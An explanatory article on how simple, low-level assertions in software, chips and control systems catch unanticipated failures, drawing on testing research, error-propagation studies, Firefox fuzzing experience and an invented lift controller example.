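# Low-level trivial assertions in the testing of complex engineered systems

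## What assertions are and what makes one trivial

An assertion is a condition that must hold while a system runs, and that a tool or the system itself checks. Programmers write assertions into source code, chip designers attach them to signals inside a circuit, and control engineers use them to reject physically impossible sensor readings. Some assertions take days to work out, but trivial ones are so obvious that writing them down feels like a waste of time, such as that a count is never negative or that a guard is shut while the machine behind it is turning. Trivial assertions deserve separate study because they can expose failures that their writers did not anticipate.

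### A lift and four checks

The controller of a lift (an elevator) might have three states: stopped with doors open, stopped with doors closed, and moving. A state is the condition of a system at one instant, and a state transition is a single step from one state to the next. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, points out that testers sometimes use "state" to mean a snapshot of the whole configuration and sometimes a label that stands for a large set of snapshots. Both senses apply to the lift, where "moving" is a label and each snapshot it covers also includes the floor number, the speed and the reading of an electrical contact on the door lock. A trace is the recorded sequence of snapshots from one run.

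There are six possible changes from one of the three labels to another, and a working lift makes only four of them. It can close its open doors. Once they are closed, it can open them again or start moving, and when moving it can stop with its doors still closed. It does not start moving with its doors open or go straight from moving to open doors.

Four checks follow almost without thought. Write *f*(*t*) for the floor number at step *t* and *v*(*t*) for the speed.

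- Doors are closed while moving: whenever the label at step *t* is "moving", the lock contact reads "locked".
- The floor number changes by at most one per step: |*f*(*t*+1) − *f*(*t*)| ≤ 1.
- Only listed transitions occur: from step *t* to step *t*+1 the label either stays the same or makes one of the four permitted changes.
- Speed stays within its limit: |*v*(*t*)| ≤ *v*max.

The door check and the speed check each look at a single snapshot and state invariants, which are conditions that hold in every state a correct system can reach. The floor check and the transition check compare neighbouring snapshots, but a controller that stores the previous floor and label alongside the current ones can treat them as invariants too. Conditions that span a longer stretch of the trace call for a monitor, a program or circuit that reads the trace as it grows. Even simple checks rely on assumptions.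 If snapshots of a fast lift are ten seconds apart, for example, the floor check will raise a false alarm when the lift is working correctly.

The obvious test of the whole system, by contrast, is whether the passenger reaches the floor requested. The invented trace below shows a trip from floor 2 to floor 4, sampled once a second, in a lift with a speed limit of 1.6 metres per second.

| Second | Controller's label | Floor | Speed (m/s) | Lock contact |
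|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stopped, doors open | 2 | 0 | open |
| 1 | stopped, doors closed | 2 | 0 | locked |
| 2 | moving | 2 | 1.0 | locked |
| 3 | moving | 3 | 1.5 | locked |
| 4 | moving | 3 | 1.5 | open |
| 5 | moving | 4 | 1.0 | locked |
| 6 | stopped, doors closed | 4 | 0 | locked |
| 7 | stopped, doors open | 4 | 0 | open |

The passenger asked for floor 4 and got there, so the end-to-end test passes. The door check fails at second 4, when the lock opened briefly while the elevator was moving. The other three checks pass. The transition check passes because the controller's label read "moving" throughout.

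Engineers have standard terms for what happened at second 4. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues distinguish between a fault, an error and a failure. The fault is the cause, here perhaps a worn latch. The error is the part of the system's state that is wrong and may lead to a failure, here a lock that is open while the lift moves. A failure is an event at the system's boundary, where the service that users receive departs from correct service, as it would if the doors opened between floors. A fault that has not yet produced an error is dormant, as the latch may have been for months.

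Avižienis and colleagues note that many errors never reach the outside of a system, and the lift's error was one of them. A system's observability is the extent to which people can see such internal events from the places where they look. The same taxonomy also counts it as a failure when a system meets its specification but the specification described the job badly. Such a defect in the requirements is a specification bug. If the lift's requirements had mentioned only floors and speeds, every line of that table would have complied with them.

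An oracle is whatever decides whether a run went right or wrong. Barr and colleagues trace the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. In their survey, they treat an oracle as a function *D* that accepts or rejects a record *a* of what testers did to a system and what they observed. They compare *D* with an imaginary oracle *G* that is always right. *D* is sound if everything it accepts is correct, *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct, *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*).

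By these definitions, the door check is complete as long as the contact reads correctly, because no properly working lift breaks the rule. It is far from sound, because a lift that never leaves the ground floor always passes it and the other three checks. A violation therefore proves that something is faulty, but very little follows from a pass. The end-to-end test is also unsound, as the table shows, but it misses different faults, which is a good reason to run both.

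### Properties, tests and error handling

Foster (2008), in *Applied Assertion-Based Verification*, a survey of industrial practice in chip design, distinguishes between "property" and "assertion", which engineers often use interchangeably. A property is a statement of design intent, and an assertion is an implementation of a property that a tool evaluates. Foster gives the example of an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of several units may use a shared resource, with the property that its two "grant" signals are never on together. An engineer can use this property in three ways. If the engineer asserts it, the tool reports any trace that breaks it. If the engineer assumes it, the tool discards the traces that break it. If the engineer covers it, the tool reports when the stated behaviour has occurred.

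This choice can determine whether the tool finds a fault. Suppose an engineer tests the lift's motor control on its own and assumes that the doors are closed while the lift is moving. The tool will then never produce a trace like the one above, so it will miss the open lock, which checking the same sentence as an assertion would have exposed.

An assertion also differs from a test with an expected answer. Such a test fixes an input and the output that should follow, for example pressing 4 on floor 2 and arriving at floor 4, so somebody has to work out the right answer for every case. The door check needs no expected answer and applies to any trip, including ten thousand random ones that nobody has looked at. But an assertion can only test behaviour that some input brings about, so the door check has nothing to test while the lift sits idle.

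Error handling is harder to separate from assertions, because both can appear in code as a test followed by some action if the test fails. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, separates the two by what the programmer expects. Passengers put their hands between closing doors every day, so the controller needs ordinary code that reopens the doors. That case is special but expected, and in Meyer's scheme it does not belong in an assertion. Assertions state the conditions that software needs in order to work, and a violation at run time always indicates a bug. The bug is in the caller if the violated condition was one the caller had to meet, and in the routine if it was one the routine had to guarantee.

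Meyer was writing about software, and the rule needs loosening for a machine, because a worn latch can make the door check fail even when every line of the program is correct. A violation still never occurs in normal operation and always means a fault in the code, the hardware or the check itself.

Meyer also criticizes defensive programming, the habit of adding every check one can think of on the ground that extra checks do no harm. He argues that each check adds code, which creates new ways for the program to go wrong and so leads to further checks. His objection is to code that handles the bad case inside the routine and so becomes part of what the program does, rather than to trivial assertions, even though these are redundant almost by design. Eiffel, the programming language in which Meyer put these ideas into practice, lets programmers choose whether to monitor assertions at run time,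 and a correct program gives the same results either way. Still, somebody has to write and maintain every check, and a wrong one wastes time.

### Where a check looks and how obvious it is

The term "low-level trivial assertion" combines two ideas that are easily confused. An assertion is low-level if it checks an internal signal, a variable or a single step rather than the system's overall result. Foster divides chip assertions the same way, into those about internal structures, such as a queue inside one block, and end-to-end assertions that span several blocks. An assertion is trivial if it is easy to state and so plainly true of a working system that it hardly seems worth checking.

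All four lift checks are both low-level and trivial, but a low-level assertion can be harder to write. A lift that travels at speed *v* and brakes at a steady rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, so at every step the distance left to the end of the shaft should be at least that much. At 1.5 metres per second, with braking of 1 metre per second squared, the stopping distance is about 1.1 metres. The check uses only two internal quantities, yet whoever writes it must know how hard the brakes can pull with a full car. An assertion can also be trivial without being low-level. "The lift lets people out only at floors the building has" is trivial, but it concerns only the result. A promise that no caller waits more than ninety seconds, whatever buttons other people press, is neither low-level nor trivial.

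A trivial assertion differs from a vacuous one in that it can fail, though only in a system that has gone wrong. Meyer observes that the weakest possible assertion is the constant True, which every state satisfies. It is vacuous because it can never fail, and so can never find a fault. In practice, a programmer can easily make a trivial assertion vacuous by accident. If the programmer computes the label "moving" from the lock contact, so that the label can only read "moving" when the contact reads "locked", the door check compares the contact with itself. It will pass on every trip, including one with the doors wide open and a stuck contact. To be useful, the check has to compare two values that can conflict.

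A trivial assertion is most similar to what Barr and colleagues call an implicit oracle, which detects faults that are obvious in any program, such as a crash, without a specification. Writing a trivial assertion takes slightly more knowledge, because someone has to know a basic fact about the system, such as that a lift keeps its doors shut while moving.

### From proof to testing

The idea goes back at least to *Checking a large routine* (Turing, 1949), a talk at the inaugural conference of the EDSAC computer in Cambridge. Turing compared checking a program to checking a sum. Because of the carries, someone checking the total of five four-digit numbers must go through the whole calculation at one sitting. If the person who did the sum also writes down the total of each column (34, 17, 29 and 23 in Turing's example), the checker can verify each column separately and then do one small addition.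 Turing wanted programmers to help checkers in the same way, by making assertions about the states the machine can reach, and demonstrated the method on a routine that computes factorials by repeated addition.

*How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021), a lecture on the field's founding papers, traces the idea's later history. Robert Floyd rediscovered it in 1967, attaching a proposition to each arrow of a flowchart. Suppose that whenever the proposition before a command is true, the one after it is true as well. Then if the first proposition is true at the start, the last is true at the end, however many commands the machine executes. In 1969 Tony Hoare moved the method from flowcharts to program text with the notation *P*{*Q*}*R*, which means that if *P* is true before program *Q* starts, *R* will be true when it ends. Meyer's design by contract then made such conditions part of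 the program, as preconditions that a caller must meet, postconditions that a routine must ensure, and class invariants that constrain all the routines of one class.

Turing, Floyd and Hoare wanted to prove programs correct, and a trivial assertion is seldom enough for that. *Assertions* (Hoare, 2003) presents the first program Hoare proved correct, which divides one whole number by another through repeated subtraction. The proof relies on the invariant dividend = quotient × divisor + remainder, which holds before and after every pass through the loop. The assertion "the quotient is never negative" is also true on every pass, but it proves almost nothing about division.

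In practice, assertions were used differently. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the designers of Euclid, a 1977 programming language, already intended a theorem prover to delete the assertions it could prove and the compiler to turn the rest into run-time checks. Rosenblum (1995), in *A Practical Approach to Programming With Assertions*, still found little widespread use of assertions, and partly blamed tools that fitted badly into programmers' existing environments. Eight years later, *Assertions* reported more than a quarter of a million of them in the code of Microsoft's Office products, where they served mainly as a test oracle. Large test suites ran unattended overnight, and a failed assertion saved the program's state for a programmer to study in the morning. Microsoft's code may not represent the whole industry, but Hoare recalled in *Retrospective* (2009) his surprise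 at finding that developers relied on assertions to detect and locate errors, not to prove programs correct.

That change of purpose made weak assertions useful, because an assertion checked in an overnight test run doesn't have to be strong enough to support the next step of a proof. It only has to be true of a working system and capable of failing in a broken one.

### Unanticipated failures

An unanticipated failure is a failure whose cause nobody had listed when the check that caught it was written. Only the cause has to be unanticipated. Whoever wrote the door check must have imagined a lift moving with its doors unlocked, since the check describes exactly that, but may never have imagined that a new motor would shake the shaft at a frequency that works a worn latch loose between floors.

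A cause is "listed" if it was written down somewhere, such as in a hazard analysis, a test plan or a code comment, specifically enough that somebody could have built a test to produce it. "The latch spring might break" is specific enough, but "the lock might fail" is not. Without such a rule the term is useless, because after the event nearly any failure can look like something that somebody once worried about. A failure is unanticipated if this team did not list its cause, even if a more careful team might have.

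At second 4 the door check caught an error, but no failure in the strict sense followed, because the passenger arrived safely. When a check fires that early, "failure" refers more loosely to the failure that the error could have led to.

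## Why errors inside a system stay hidden from its outputs

A fault can go through thousands of tests without changing any result that a tester checks. Several events have to happen in order before a fault causes a visible failure, and an assertion placed near the fault can catch the error after fewer of them. How much this helps depends on how often errors disappear before they reach the output, and studies disagree widely on how often that happens.

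### The chain from fault to failure

The method in *PIE* (Voas, 1992) is named after the three probabilities it estimates for any part of a program: propagation, infection and execution. Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, put them in the order in which they occur. For a fault to affect the output, an input must first make the faulty code run (execution). The code must then leave the program's data in a wrong state (infection), and that wrong state must reach the output (propagation). If it never does, Voas and Miller call the error cancelled.

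Faulty code can run without corrupting the program's data. If a programmer writes 2*x* where the program needs *x*², the two expressions give the same value when *x* is 0 or 2, so the data stay correct for those inputs.

Voas and Miller estimate the probabilities one code location at a time, using random inputs that follow the program's expected use. For execution, they add a print statement at the location and count how many inputs trigger it. For infection, they alter the code slightly and count how often the change produces different data, so 345 differences in 1,000 passes give an estimate of 0.345. For propagation, they pause the program just after the location, put a random value into a variable and let the program continue. If the output changes in 3 runs out of 10, the estimate is 0.3. Testers can use the method without knowing where the faults are, because it identifies places where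 a fault could go undetected. Its main weakness is that real faults may not behave like random values.

Later work added a fourth condition, revealability, which means that the test needs an oracle that notices an error once it has propagated. *Leveraging Propagated Infection to Crossfire Mutants* (2024) describes the resulting model, RIPR (reachability, infection, propagation and revealability). In *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis*, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2019) give the example of a program that stores a set of items and a version number, which should rise by one whenever an item is added. When they removed the code that raises the number, the test still passed because it added an item and checked only the size of the set. The test could access the incorrect version number but had no assertion about it.

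### What a nearby check gains

Let *E* be the probability that a run exercises the faulty code, *I* the probability that the state then becomes wrong, and *P* the probability that the wrong state changes the output. If the tester recognises every wrong output, the chance of detecting the fault in one run is

*E* × *I* × *P*.

A check right beside the fault doesn't need the error to travel. It only needs the wrong state to violate the condition, which happens with some probability *c*, so its chance of detection is

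*E* × *I* × *c*.

Over *n* independent runs, a test with chance *p* per run finds the fault with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If, for illustration, *E* = 0.05, *I* = 0.2, *P* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.3, the output test detects the fault with probability 0.0001 per run and the internal check with probability 0.003. Over 1,000 runs, the output test has about a 10% chance of finding the fault, and the internal check about 95%. The output test would need about 30,000 runs to reach 95%.

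*E* and *I* are the same in both formulas, so the check's whole advantage over the output test comes from *c* being thirty times as large as *P*. If *P* were 0.9, the same check would do worse than the output test. The value of *c* also differs from fault to fault. For example, an assertion that a lift never exceeds its speed limit has a *c* of zero for any fault that only makes the lift too slow.

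Testers can also easily write a check whose *c* is close to zero for the faults it is meant to catch. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) found several such checks in an air traffic control simulator. Aircraft that have to wait fly a racetrack-shaped holding pattern, and one test compared the pattern's width with twice the turning radius, allowing an error of 6% either way. Changing a speed in the code from 230 to 200 knots made the pattern 24% narrower, but the test still passed because it calculated the expected radius by calling the simulator's own function at the same wrong speed. When Canedo took the expected value from published flight procedures instead, the tests caught 8 more of 46 planted faults. All the measurements come from one system, but a door check that compares a lift's lock contact with itself has the same flaw.

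### How wrong values disappear

The simplest way for an error to disappear is for the program to overwrite the wrong value before using it. Arithmetic can also remove an error. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs with Real Faults* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gives a short function that should add 2 to a number but multiplies it by 3. Given 5, it produces 15 instead of 7. The next step takes the remainder after division by 4, which is 3 in both cases, so the final answer is right. Only a check between the two steps would show the error for this input. Given 4, the function returns 0 instead of 2.

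Taking a remainder hides errors because it turns many possible values into a few. A wrong whole number unrelated to the correct one still leaves the same remainder after division by 4 about a quarter of the time. Voas and Miller measure this narrowing with the domain/range ratio, the number of possible inputs to an operation divided by the number of possible outputs. They advise designers to confine operations with high ratios to small, simple modules, and to let modules return more of their internal state. Returning more state conflicts with the usual advice to hide a module's workings from the rest of the program. An internal assertion avoids some of that conflict because it can check the state without exposing it to other modules.

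Rounding and averaging can also hide errors. In *Correctness Attraction*, Danglot, Preux and colleagues (2016) changed single values in running programs and studied why the output often stayed correct. In a program that finds edges in images, making one pixel slightly brighter had no effect because a later step averaged brightness over eight cells. In a program that computes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, adding 1 to a message's length made no difference because the next operation divided by 64 and dropped the remainder. A third program, which found the roots of an equation by repeated approximation, usually recovered from a wrong value by taking a few more steps.

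Feedback control hides errors in physical systems in much the same way. Suppose a radiator valve sticks half closed. The thermostat keeps the boiler on for longer and the room stays at 20 degrees, so anyone who checks only the temperature sees nothing wrong. The boiler's running time would reveal the problem, perhaps weeks before a night too cold for the boiler to keep up. Redundancy also hides errors, by design. If a controller takes the majority reading of three sensors, one broken sensor doesn't affect the result, but after a second one breaks the controller may have no reliable majority. A check that all three sensors agree would detect the first breakage while the vote still gives the right answer.

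Other errors persist but are too small to matter in a short test. Weiss, Gautham and colleagues (2021) describe one in *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems*. A rounding error in the computer of an American Patriot air defence system in Saudi Arabia grew the longer the system ran, until, in February 1991, the system misjudged the path of an incoming missile, which killed 28 soldiers.

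### How often errors fail to reach the output

Failed error propagation occurs when a fault makes the internal state wrong but the output stays right. The highest rates come from experiments that disturb programs artificially. Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, inserted a random value 9,743,720 times into deeply nested programs produced by simulated evolution, and 99.7% of test outputs didn't change. In programs evolved to compute Fibonacci numbers, the effect fell exponentially with depth, between *e*^(−depth/3) and *e*^(−depth/5). A disturbance ten levels down would therefore have between 4% and 14% of the effect it would have at the top. People seldom write programs nested this deeply.

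Danglot and colleagues used ten Java programs of more ordinary design, each 42 to 568 lines long. In each run they made one change, either adding 1 to a whole number or flipping a true/false value. They tried every place and moment where the change was possible for their chosen inputs. Of 2,917,701 runs, 68% still gave a fully correct output. For changes to whole numbers, the share of correct outputs ranged from 29% in the hash program to 94% in the edge finder.

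These figures overstate how many errors stay hidden, because some of the changes were harmless. Quicksort, a common sorting method, picks one item and compares the others with it. It sorts correctly whichever item it picks, so picking a different one isn't an error. An assertion that checked for the original choice would only raise false alarms.

Jahangirova and colleagues studied 386 real bugs from six open-source Java projects. They generated tests that exercised the faulty lines, ran the faulty and corrected versions side by side, and compared the variables at matching points. When they tested single methods (the small routines that make up a Java program), they found no failed error propagation in 258,372 runs. The fault changed something visible from outside the method in 54% of runs, and in the rest the state never went wrong. One reason they found no hidden errors is that many of the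 bugs were very close to the method's exit. In 35% of the methods, the correction changed the return statement or added a branch that ended the method early. But the researchers didn't compare values inside loops, so they would have missed errors that appeared and disappeared there.

The result changed when they tested a whole program, Closure Compiler, which shrinks JavaScript files. The faulty code ran 528 times, producing wrong output in 424 runs and a wrong state but correct output in another 60 (11.4%). That makes *P* about 0.88, far above the 0.01 in the earlier calculation. The estimate is fragile because a single bug accounted for 41 of the 60 runs. Earlier studies that Jahangirova and colleagues reviewed reported rates from under 10% to 78%, and the highest came from only 12 real faults in one C program.

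Internal checks can be worth writing even if *P* is usually that high. Jahangirova and colleagues could compare every output with that of the corrected program, but a tester looking for an unknown bug has no corrected program. In *Ripples of a Mutation*, Du, Palepu and Jones (2024) examined more than 1.1 million test runs of programs with small planted faults. Once a fault had made the state wrong, the error often lasted to the end of the run, but the test didn't always fail. The tests would have caught many of the faults they missed if they had checked the incorrect state.

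Vera-Pérez and colleagues studied why tests miss faults, using 312 cases from 15 Java projects in which they had removed a method's entire body and every test still passed. In 37% of the cases, the removal didn't change the program's state with the inputs the tests used. In another 37%, the state changed but the difference never reached the test, and in 27% the difference reached the test, which didn't check it. Differences were more likely to be lost when more method calls separated the removed code from the test.

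These results support placing assertions at the boundaries between components rather than on every line of code. Jahangirova and colleagues recommend strong checks where a method returns its result, and checks on intermediate results when testing a whole system. These checks are close enough to an error to catch it before later components erase it, and there are far fewer of them to write and maintain.

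### Finding the cause sooner

An internal check is useful even when the output test would have found the same fault, because it shows where to look. Weiss and colleagues describe a program in which one variable goes wrong at the second step and corrupts another at the fourth. The program overwrites the first variable at the fifth step, and the output goes wrong at the sixth. By then nothing in the program's memory shows the original mistake. A check on the first variable would have stopped the program at the second step, while the wrong value was still in memory.

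Foster reports that chip design teams using assertions cut the time they spent debugging simulations by "as much as 50%". The figure is based on two papers, one from 2000 about a tool that generates checks from formal specifications, and one from 2008 about verifying a processor that runs 32 threads at once. Because 50% is the top of a range, an average project should save less. Foster also cites industry surveys in which debugging makes up 60% of chip verification work. If both figures held for the same project, assertions would save up to 30% of its verification work.

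Adding checks can disturb a program whose behaviour depends on exact timing. Weiss and colleagues warn that debugging print statements can make some faults vanish and others appear, and assertions that run as extra software carry the same risk. Many modern processors have circuits that record what a program does with little effect on its speed, and a separate monitor can check that record.

### Why assertions need varied inputs

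Assertions improve observability but not controllability, which is how far the inputs can bring about a given internal event. Engineers already used both ideas to assess hardware when *Testability of Software Components* applied them to software. Foster points out that a simulation may have complete control over a chip's input pins and still rarely trigger a particular structure deep inside it. In the formula, a check replaces *P* with *c* but doesn't change *E*, so no assertion will find the fault if *E* is zero.

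The Closure Compiler experiment shows how small *E* can be. The 5,070 input files exercised only 22 of the 132 bugs. No assertions in the faulty code, however many or well written, would have caught the other 110.

A test needs input data and a way to judge behaviour. The essay *assertions and tests* (2003) notes that assertions supply only part of the second. Random inputs can supply the data with little effort, because an assertion doesn't need an expected answer for each input.

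dtornow225, in *Issue 48*, a newsletter on programming, gives an example in which a program can undo a group of changes to a collection of items. For every change, the program records the opposite change, so inserting an item records a deletion. To undo the group, it carries out the recorded changes in reverse order, and before each deletion an assertion requires that the item exists. The test makes random insertions, updates and deletions, and passes unless an assertion fails.

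The code as printed contains a fault that this kind of test can find. It records the deletion before attempting the insertion, and keeps the record even if the insertion fails because the item already exists. If a user inserts item 7 twice and then undoes the changes, the program tries to delete item 7 twice, and the assertion fails the second time. Whether a random test triggers this failure depends on its inputs. If each test makes ten insertions, with item numbers drawn from 1 to 20, about 93% of tests include a repeat. With numbers drawn from 1 to a million, only about one test in 22,000 includes one.

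The assertion can also miss the same fault. If item 7 was in the collection from the start, a single failed insertion causes the undo step to delete it. The assertion passes because the item exists, and the user loses data.

Testers can raise *E* by carefully choosing the range of random values, or by using a fuzzer, a program that makes many altered copies of existing inputs and often keeps those that reach new code. Simply running more random tests helps less than one might expect. Canedo cites a study by Ravi and Coblenz that compared ordinary unit tests with property tests, which check general conditions on generated inputs, in 40 Python projects. Of the 1,610 planted faults that either kind detected, unit tests found 1,365 and property tests 467, although each property test was about 50 times as effective as a unit test. Property tests made 96% of their detections within the first 350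 inputs. After that, a tester would probably gain more from a different input generator or a new assertion than from another thousand runs.

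## Why a simple check can catch a failure nobody foresaw

For a fault that somebody has in mind, a programmer can choose a condition that the fault will break. It is less obvious why a check as plain as "the doors are closed while the lift is moving" should also catch faults that nobody has thought of. The argument that it will has four premises:

- A check forbids a set of states and names no cause, so any cause that leads to one of those states will trip it.
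- Legal states and transitions are few among the possible ones, so an arbitrary error will probably land outside them.
- The check runs in every test, whatever the tester wrote that test for.
- The check rests on different assumptions from the code it watches, so a mistake in the code is not necessarily a mistake in the check as well.

The claim about causes follows from the definition of a check. The other three claims are empirical, and they hold much better in some systems than in others.

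### One forbidden state, many causes

A check on a system's state gives the same result for the same state, however the system got there. If a lift moves with its doors unlocked, the door check fails whether a latch has worn out, a technician has damaged a cable or a programmer has put two commands in the wrong order. To test for causes instead, somebody has to think of each cause and build a test that includes it.

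A single assertion in the web browser Firefox can catch failures with many different causes. Firefox's layout engine represents each box on a web page as an object called a frame, and programmers have to write the code that creates and destroys every frame. The frames share a block of memory called an arena. When the engine destroys the arena, test versions of the browser assert that all the objects in it are already gone.

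At least 66 bugs have tripped this assertion. Jesse Ruderman, who wrote fuzzers for Firefox, reports in *Fuzzers love assertions* (2014) that about half of them could lead to crashes that an attacker could exploit. The danger comes from dangling pointers, which are references to memory that the program has released and may have reused. These bugs crash the browser only on a specially crafted test page, so a tester who waited for a crash would have seen nothing wrong. Developers couldn't have listed the 66 bugs in advance, because they would have fixed any bug they knew about in that much detail.

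Another Firefox assertion is more likely to catch hardware errors than software bugs, according to Ruderman. The layout engine overwrites deleted frames with a fixed pattern, known as poison, so that any code still using a pointer from a deleted frame crashes safely. The assertion fails if something later writes over the poison. Firefox's programmers have modified it to help tell hardware errors from software bugs.

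The arena assertion is famous because it caught so many bugs, so it is weak evidence about the average assertion, which may never fail. All 66 bugs triggered the same failure, which didn't identify the cause, so a programmer still had to work out each time which code had left a frame behind.

### How rare legal states are

How often an arbitrary error breaks a rule depends partly on how the designer stores the system's state. For a controller with eight states, a chip designer can give each state its own bit and require that exactly one bit is 1, a scheme called one-hot coding. Only 8 of the 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns are legal, so a random pattern breaks the rule 97% of the time. Flipping a single bit of a legal pattern always breaks the rule, because it either clears the only 1 or adds a second.

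The designer could also pack the eight states into three bits. All eight bit patterns are then legal, so a check that the state is one of the eight can never fail, and only a check on transitions can catch an error. If each state has two legal successors, a random successor is illegal 75% of the time. But if the wrong successor happens to be a legal one, the check never catches the error, because the controller continues from there by legal steps.

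The same formula covers both designs. If a system could be in *N* states and *L* of them are legal, a state picked at random passes the check with probability

*L*/*N* = 2^(−*r*), where *r* = log₂*N* − log₂*L*.

Here *r* is the number of redundant bits. One-hot coding uses eight bits to store three bits of information, so *r* is 5 and one random pattern in 32 passes. In the packed design, only two of the eight states can follow the previous one, so *r* is 2 and one random pattern in four passes. The check depends on this redundancy. If a system stored only the minimum number of bits and could move from any state to any other, every pattern would pass.

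Real errors seldom produce bit patterns at random, so it also matters which patterns are illegal. Suppose a programmer numbers the states 0 to 7 and stores the number in eight bits. As with one-hot coding, 248 of the 256 patterns are illegal. But flipping any of the three lowest bits turns one legal number into another, so the check misses three of the eight possible single-bit errors.

| How the controller stores eight states | Check | Random patterns rejected | Single flipped bits rejected |
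|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot, eight bits | Exactly one bit is 1 | 97% | 100% |
| Numbers 0 to 7, eight bits | Number is below 8 | 97% | 62.5% |
| Numbers 0 to 7, three bits | Number is below 8 | 0% | 0% |
| Numbers 0 to 7, three bits | New state is one of two legal successors | 75% | 67% or 100% |

The last figure depends on how the designer assigns the numbers. Flipping one bit of the correct successor gives one of three other patterns, and at most one of those can be the other legal successor. If the two successors' numbers differ in at least two bits, the transition check rejects every single-bit flip.

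Software faults are even less like random draws. A programmer who types the wrong state name puts the controller into a legal state under any coding, so one-hot coding doesn't help catch the mistake, though a transition check may.

Hiller (2000), in *Executable Assertions for Detecting Data Errors in Embedded Control Systems*, tested checks of this kind on a machine that brings landing aircraft to a stop. The aircraft hooks a cable stretched across the runway between two drums, and a computer adjusts the brake pressure on the drums. Hiller added a check to each of the 7 internal signals, out of 24, that he judged essential. Most of the checks limited a signal's value and how much it could change between readings. One signal steps through a fixed sequence, so its check listed the legal next values. Hiller then introduced errors that each flipped one of the 16 bits in one of these signals,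 and tried all 112 on 25 simulated landings with different aircraft weights and speeds.

With all seven checks on, the system detected every error in four counter signals, such as elapsed milliseconds. It detected 60% of errors in the target brake pressure, 54% in the measured pressure and only 4% in the final command to the valve. Overall, it detected 74% of errors.

Simple checks work well on counters because a counter that must rise by exactly 1 has only one valid next value, so any flipped bit fails the check. A check on a pressure reading catches less because it must allow the reading to vary. Suppose a steady 16-bit reading may change by up to 1,000 units between checks. Flipping any of its ten lowest bits changes it by 512 or less and passes, while flipping any of the other six changes it by at least 1,024 and fails. A completely random value would fail about 97% of the time, but only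 6 of the 16 possible single-bit flips would fail.

Most of the errors that got past the checks did little harm, because large errors are both more dangerous and easier to detect. Hiller counted a landing as a failure if the aircraft slowed too violently, the cable pulled on it too hard, or stopping took more than 335 metres. The checks detected the error in 99.6% of the failed landings.

However, the test made errors easier to catch than a single brief flip would be, because Hiller injected the same error every 20 milliseconds and counted one detection at any point in 40 seconds as a success. The checks also did much worse when errors could occur anywhere in memory. Among errors that caused failures, they detected 81% of those in the area holding the program's variables, but only 14% of those in the stack, where a program keeps temporary data and its place in the code. Hiller attributes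 this to stack errors often sending the program to the wrong instruction, which checks on values aren't designed to detect.

Hiller writes the chance of detecting an error anywhere in the system as

*P*detect = (*P*en × *P*prop + *P*em) × *P*ds.

*P*em is the probability that the error is in a monitored signal, and *P*en the probability that it is elsewhere. *P*prop is the probability that an error from elsewhere spreads to a monitored signal, and *P*ds the probability that a check detects an error in one. Suppose that 10% of errors strike monitored signals and 5% of the rest spread to one. With *P*ds at 0.74, the system would detect only about 11% of all errors, because even a very good check cannot detect an error that never reaches the signal it monitors. Hiller measured 10.6% for errors in random places, including the harmless ones.

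### Every test runs every check

Someone who tests a lift's alarm button probably isn't thinking about its doors. But if the lift moves with the doors unlocked during that test, the assertion that the doors stay locked during movement still fails. A team with 500 tests and 40 assertions gets up to 20,000 combinations of test and assertion.

An assertion in shared code can catch bugs in all the code that uses it. Firefox's programmers use a common type of array, a numbered list of items, with an assertion that every index lies within the list. Ruderman credits this one line with catching about 90 bugs. Another assertion, which forbids changes to a lookup table while the program steps through it, has caught more than 50. New code that uses these structures gets the checks automatically.

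Without assertions, a fuzzer can normally detect little except crashes. Ruderman reports that fuzzing two parts of Firefox exposed about 4,000 bugs through assertions, around 300 of them security bugs.

As with the earlier undo test, whether an assertion catches a failure depends a lot on how the tester chooses the random inputs. Foretellix's *Verification, coverage and maximization*, a post from a company that makes testing tools for autonomous vehicles, illustrates this with a circuit that adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides. The circuit takes two 32-bit numbers and a 2-bit code for the operation, so it has 2⁶⁶ possible inputs. If a tester does a million runs and picks the numbers evenly at random, the chance that even one run includes a zero is about 1 in 2,000, so an assertion about division by zero would almost certainly never have anything to check. Foretellix recommends reserving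 a share of the runs for values likely to cause trouble, such as zero and the largest and smallest numbers, and returning to each group many times with fresh random values.

The premise also holds only while the assertions are switched on. The arena assertion is active in Firefox's test versions but not in the public release, so it never runs on the far greater variety of pages that ordinary users visit.

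### Whether a check shares the program's mistakes

If a programmer and the person who writes a check misunderstand the system in the same way, the wrong behaviour will pass the check. In an extreme case, a test in Canedo's air traffic simulator took its expected value from the function it was testing. Having somebody else write the check doesn't rule this out, because people can make the same mistake independently.

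Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had programmers separately write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, then gave each version a million tests. Individually, the programs were extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same test much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. For example, suppose two programs each fail on one input in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million. If half of each program's failures come from the same misunderstood case, both fail on at least one input in 2,000, which is 500 times as often.

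In *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, Leveson, Cha and colleagues (1990) used programs from that experiment to find out how well people write checks. Each of 24 programmers, working alone, first wrote checks using only the requirements specification for an aerospace application, then added checks to an existing program that implemented the specification. The researchers ran the modified programs and compared the checks with voting, in which several versions of a program process the same input and any version that disagrees with the majority is presumed wrong.

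The programmers differed greatly in how well they wrote checks. Some checks that might have detected an error missed it because they were in the wrong place in the program, and there were many false alarms. Yet the checks also exposed faults that voting among all the versions had missed across a million random inputs. The researchers attributed this to a check's ability to examine a program's internal state, whereas voting compares only final results.

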